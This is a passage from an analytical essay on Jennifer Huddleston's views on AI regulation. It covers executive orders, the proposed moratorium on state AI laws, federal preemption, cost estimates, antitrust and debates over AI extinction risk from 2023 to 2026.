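Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, testified just before Huddleston. Both praised the internet policy of the 1990s, and both thought Biden had misused the Defense Production Act. But Thierer emphasized competition with China more, and he urged Congress to rely on standards negotiated among companies and other interested groups, use existing agencies, preempt conflicting state laws and let developers proceed without permission. Huddleston had recommended much the same in her November post, but in her testimony she focused on the order's faults.

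Thierer also answered more bluntly than Huddleston, though he was more willing to credit parts of the order. When Mace asked whether the Commerce Department could keep companies' secrets from China, Thierer said no, while Huddleston called for a wider discussion of cybersecurity. He described some of the order's other provisions as "more reasonable" and had welcomed its steps on skilled immigration. He noted that another president could undo an executive order "with the stroke of a pen", which proved a better forecast than Huddleston's.

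They objected that a president had acted on AI without Congress. This may be inconsistent with their position in 2018, when they accepted, with some reluctance, that agencies would govern new technologies through guidance Congress had never voted on.

The two positions are consistent on section 4.2, because a company may decline to follow soft law, whereas section 4.2 imposed a legal duty. Huddleston had also drawn this distinction before Biden signed the order. In her June 2023 comments, she recommended soft law, citing the 2018 article, and warned that an agency cannot simply declare that it has authority over AI.

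Her criticism of the rest of the order is harder to reconcile with her earlier views. Much of what remained was soft law. For instance, the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines that would promote "consensus industry standards" and help developers run their own tests. These guidelines were close to what Huddleston had recommended nine months before the hearing, but she did not mention them in her testimony. She faulted the order for nudging agencies to "do something" even where it left the choice to them. She did not object to all executive orders on AI, since she cited Trump's 2019 order with approval. Her dislike of voluntary guidance seems to have come from the order's emphasis on risk. A president needs more authority to give orders to private companies than to tell agencies to hold back, but that difference cannot explain an objection to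 guidance that was voluntary.

Section 4.3 does support her suspicion. It directed officials to incorporate the institute's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for power grids and other critical infrastructure, and then take steps to make those guidelines mandatory. Companies in those industries had good reason to treat the voluntary framework as a draft of binding rules.

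## State AI laws, federal bills and warnings of catastrophe, 2025 and 2026

After Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, Huddleston's main worry became state AI laws. In a late-2025 post for the Cato Institute, she wrote that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills and passed more than 160 laws. An earlier version of her Cato biography had left AI out of her subjects, but a later one listed it first.

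### The moratorium

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Thierer wrote that guide with Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who also writes for Cato.

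Huddleston backed the idea on 12 June in a post, *Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation*. She cited as precedents Section 230 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which she credits with preventing a patchwork of state internet laws. In September 2025 comments to the Justice Department, she added that a moratorium would give Congress time to debate AI policy while general laws stayed in force.

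The 1998 tax law is only a loose precedent for the AI moratorium. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* objects that the 1998 law lasted three years and covered only taxes, whereas the House text covered even state documentation rules. Congress kept renewing the tax ban and made it permanent in 2016. That history supports Huddleston's view that such a measure can last, but it also gives opponents reason to doubt that a ten-year pause would end after ten years.

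Seventeen Republican governors wrote against the moratorium, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out of the bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). One of its leading opponents was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her state had passed the first law protecting musicians from AI clones of their voices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* gives that law as an example of what a moratorium might have prevented. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill later in 2025, but Congress rejected that attempt too.

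### The case for one national rule

Huddleston argues that AI is almost always interstate commerce. A company may train a model in one state, run it on computers in another and sell it in all fifty. The Constitution gives Congress power over such commerce, so she concludes that any general rules for AI should come from Congress and "not California or Texas".

Huddleston is most concerned about state laws that regulate the AI model itself. A developer cannot easily build a separate model for each state, so it may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere or keep a product off the American market to avoid breaking one state's law. Her usual example is Colorado, which passed the country's first broad AI law and then delayed it, partly because of the cost.

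Colorado is an awkward example for Huddleston's point, because its law concerned AI used in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing, and a company could sell a chatbot there without offering it for those purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is a better example because it requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans, which people outside California can then read too.

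She also argues, as she did about privacy, that differing state laws hurt small companies most. Even laws meant to help companies can do this. If every state ran its own regulatory sandbox and none recognised the others' approvals, a start-up would have to apply fifty times. This is one of her better points, because one can accept it without thinking the rules themselves are bad.

To people who fear that preemption would leave the public unprotected, Huddleston repeats her 2023 point that existing laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, cover AI too. States could clarify that using AI is no excuse. They would also keep control of what happens within their borders, including:

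- how their own agencies and police forces use AI
- what those agencies buy
- how they use the data that the state collects.

She and Travis Fisher, a Cato colleague, have also urged states to reform energy policy, which would help AI companies without regulating AI.

### What the cost figures measure

In the September 2025 comments, Huddleston wrote that the current patchwork of privacy laws would cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032, and that California had expected initial compliance with its own privacy law to cost more than $55 billion.

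The trillion-dollar figure comes from a January 2022 report by Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They estimated what state laws would cost out-of-state businesses over ten years if all fifty states passed them. Huddleston attached the figure to the "current" patchwork, which makes it sound like the cost of existing laws, but by her own count a little over 19 states had passed comprehensive laws.

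She cites a 2019 CNBC report for the $55 billion figure, which comes from an assessment that California commissioned before its law took effect. The consultants assumed a one-off cost of about $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500, then multiplied by the number of businesses they expected the law to cover. A single federal law with the same requirements would have cost those businesses about the same, so most of the $55 billion is the cost of privacy regulation itself, and the figure is weak evidence of the cost of having different rules in different states.

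Neither figure concerns AI, and neither accounts for benefits to consumers. Huddleston presents them as a warning of what might happen to AI, and says the patchwork of state laws is easier to measure in privacy. But AI laws could cost far less per state. A website that collects visitors' data may fall under every state's privacy law, while the California AI act applies to a handful of developers and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

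AI laws may still affect small firms that they do not name. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, argues that rules on the largest models also affect companies that build products on them. This is plausible, but the costs would be indirect, and Huddleston's privacy figures do not estimate them.

### Objections to the patchwork argument

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), data scientist Nathan Sanders and computer security writer Bruce Schneier reject the complaint about compliance outright. They point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation, and that AI companies, some among the richest in the world, already comply with European rules much stricter than any American state's.

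Huddleston wrote in June 2026 that companies had initially been unable to launch some AI products in Europe because of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. So companies can comply with European rules, but customers may wait longer or go without. The examples of cars and drugs also support her argument more than Sanders and Schneier allow. Federal standards govern the safety of both, and a state generally cannot set its own crash standard where a federal one covers the same feature. But Congress built those federal systems before it displaced state rules, while the 2025 moratorium would have displaced state rules without a federal system in place.

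Sanders and Schneier's stronger argument, about speed, is that states should try different rules and adjust them as problems appear, because Congress has done almost nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a similar view among opponents of preemption, who value experiments over uniformity when a technology is changing fast and note that states already oversee fields such as policing and education. Huddleston has warned about the pacing problem since 2018, and it is hard to see why it should count against fifty state legislatures but not against a ten-year ban on replacing their laws. She replies that any fixed rule will be wrong about the future, whoever writes it, so the safest course is to write few of them. That approach works for harms that courts can remedy afterwards.

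Her reliance on general law also has a drafting problem. Preemption proposals usually exempt "generally applicable" laws, but experts disagree about what that phrase covers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* explains. At a minimum, the law must not single out AI. If a state amended its discrimination law to say that it covers hiring software, the sort of clarification Huddleston recommends, the law might therefore lose the exemption.

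General law also acts mostly after someone has suffered harm. Turner Lee (2025), in *Shaping the future of AI through responsible innovation*, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should promote ethical frameworks in the design of AI systems and monitor the "unknowns" of the technology. She listed "the irreparable errors of machines" among the dangers. Someone who shares that concern will want developers to have duties before release, which a fraud statute does not impose.

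Other critics doubt that the patchwork is as bad as Huddleston fears. The Consumer Federation of America found 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 and stressed that very few became law. Huddleston's count of 160 laws is more relevant than her count of bills, but it too mixes rules on models, rules on particular uses, and laws that only order a study and so require nothing of developers.

An objection from the right may carry more weight with Republicans. Hayden (2026) reviewed state AI laws in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. He concluded that the laws show growing agreement among Americans about how to govern AI. His summary, *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, contrasts this with the "dire 'patchwork'" that the Trump administration describes. Later events gave him some support. Two Democratic states passed laws on companion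 chatbots in 2025, and six more states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed the same or similar laws in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

Fourteen chatbot laws would still be a patchwork if each defined a chatbot differently. On frontier models, though, the states have so far copied one another. Engine reports that in 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier-model law, which follows the transparency rules of California and New York and adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. OpenAI, one of the companies Huddleston expected to suffer under state rules, endorsed the Illinois bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few big states in effect write the national rule. Huddleston was right that large states would end up setting terms for everyone, but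 the fear that their demands would conflict looks weaker, at least for these laws.

### Market power

Sanders and Schneier worry most about the concentration of power in a few AI companies, which they think only the states can now check. Huddleston had already disputed the premise in an April 2025 statement to the House subcommittee on antitrust, arguing that the industry was too young for anyone to say who would dominate it. She described AI as a chain of markets, from chips to models to applications, with competition at every stage, and recalled that commentators had once worried about the market power of Nokia, Yahoo and MySpace.

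She warned that even a failed antitrust case would divert money and attention from research, and that hostility to successful American companies could help China. As in her 2021 writing on the Federal Trade Commission, she wanted the government to prove harm to consumers before acting.

Huddleston's three examples of dominant companies that lost their position are selective. Google was also an early internet leader, and in 2024 a federal judge found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Rivals sometimes displace a dominant company without help, but her examples cannot show how often. The statement is more convincing as advice to wait for evidence than as a finding that the market is healthy.

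### Preemption by executive order

After the moratorium failed, the Trump administration drafted an executive order against state AI laws, and the draft leaked in November 2025. Huddleston supported the aim but doubted the method. She saw nothing new in telling the Justice Department to consider suing states, since it could already do so. She was more troubled by a plan to have the Federal Trade Commission examine state laws that affect the truthfulness of AI output, because she thought a federal judgment about truth would threaten free speech as much as a state one. The draft also tied federal broadband money to states' AI policies. She wrote that creating what amounted to legislation by executive order "raises concerns regardless of the administration".

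Huddleston thought the order was unlikely to be issued, but Trump signed it on 11 December. The Institute for Law & AI found the final text extremely similar to the draft. In her reaction for the Cato Institute, she nevertheless called it "a positive step" because it recognised the danger of a patchwork of state laws and treated AI as a national matter. She repeated that the next president could revoke it and that its directions to the Federal Trade Commission worried her. She did not repeat her objection to the broadband conditions.

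Huddleston was much warmer toward Trump's order than she had been toward Biden's in her testimony against it. Her reason was that Trump's order aimed at disruptive policy and not at the development of technology. The orders also differ legally, since Biden's placed duties directly on companies while Trump's mostly told officials to sue, study and propose. The exception is the broadband conditions, which put pressure on states after Congress had twice declined to do so. By the standard she used in 2024, Huddleston might have been expected to press the issue.

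The order could not cancel a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has fought each federal attempt at preemption since that December, argues that no president or agency can cancel one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Huddleston largely agrees about the practical effect. She wrote that little would change unless the government won in court, and she has always preferred a statute.

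In September 2025, Huddleston asked Congress for a statute that would be "a ceiling not a floor", citing comments on a federal privacy framework that she and Emma Hopp, a Cato co-author, had filed in April. She had been disappointed that a 2022 privacy bill blocked new state laws but left many existing ones alone. She also warned Congress against replacing fifty regulators with a single, very powerful one. In her view, the Department of Transportation should handle driverless cars, for instance, but should not gain authority over chatbots just because they can give directions. Her model is the federal law on children's online privacy, which gives the Federal Trade Commission defined powers to deal with a defined harm.

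### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal AI standard that would override state laws. That month, on the Cato Podcast episode *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026), Huddleston and her colleague Ryan Bourne discussed the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, a New York proposal to regulate the advice chatbots give, and the public fears that were making restrictions popular.

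Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then produced a 300-page draft bill. In a June response published by the Cato Institute (2026), Huddleston welcomed the draft, "regardless of its specifics", as a sign that Congress had accepted its constitutional role. She left the details for later analysis and restated her four principles from 2023. She wrote that trying to predict where AI was going in 2026 was like trying to predict the internet in 1996. She accepted that cybersecurity and government use might need specific rules.

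Her colleague Juan Londoño has since produced much of Cato's commentary on particular proposals. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published in October, Londoño (2026) assessed a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and argued that a federal law could help only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute".

Recent proposals in Congress have moved away from Huddleston's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the closest to Huddleston's position because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced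 model, the kind of licensing Huddleston has opposed since 2023. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

These bills combine the two outcomes Huddleston most wanted to avoid, a new federal regulator for AI and a continuing patchwork of state laws. After the November elections, Londoño argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto could push members who favour heavy regulation towards something lighter. A veto could equally end in stalemate, leaving the state laws in force. On 2 December, a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate debated preemption on a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

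### Warnings from inside the companies

By then the debate had also turned to whether AI might kill everyone. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Coxon wrote that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so (Center for Data Innovation, *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

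Sceptics responded quickly. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and a distraction from harms that AI was already causing. He still thought Coxon was a credible witness to what people in the laboratories believed.

Huddleston published *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* on 14 September. According to its summary line, "we've found better solutions to the concerns" that balance the risks and let technology progress "without shutting down innovation". Frazier (2026) had taken a similar middle position in February in *The AI Future*, recommending "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance" and rejecting predictions of both certain doom and endless prosperity.

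Huddleston's title and Hubinger's estimate could both be correct. If the chance of extinction is 10%, AI will probably not end the world, but most people would still want to do a great deal about the risk. A 10% risk would not meet the test of likelihood that Huddleston set in 2023. Her critics can fairly say that no one would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. She can fairly answer that Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, not based on past cases, and that a law needs stronger evidence. But there are no past cases of a catastrophe that has never happened, so her test may be impossible to meet in time.

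Her 17 November post, *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, has the same difficulty. In the summary line, Huddleston bases her case on global competitiveness. Open models also fit her antitrust argument, since they let newcomers build without first paying for a model of their own. But a developer who has released a model's weights cannot take them back, so if a release proved dangerous, the government could punish someone afterwards but could not undo the release.
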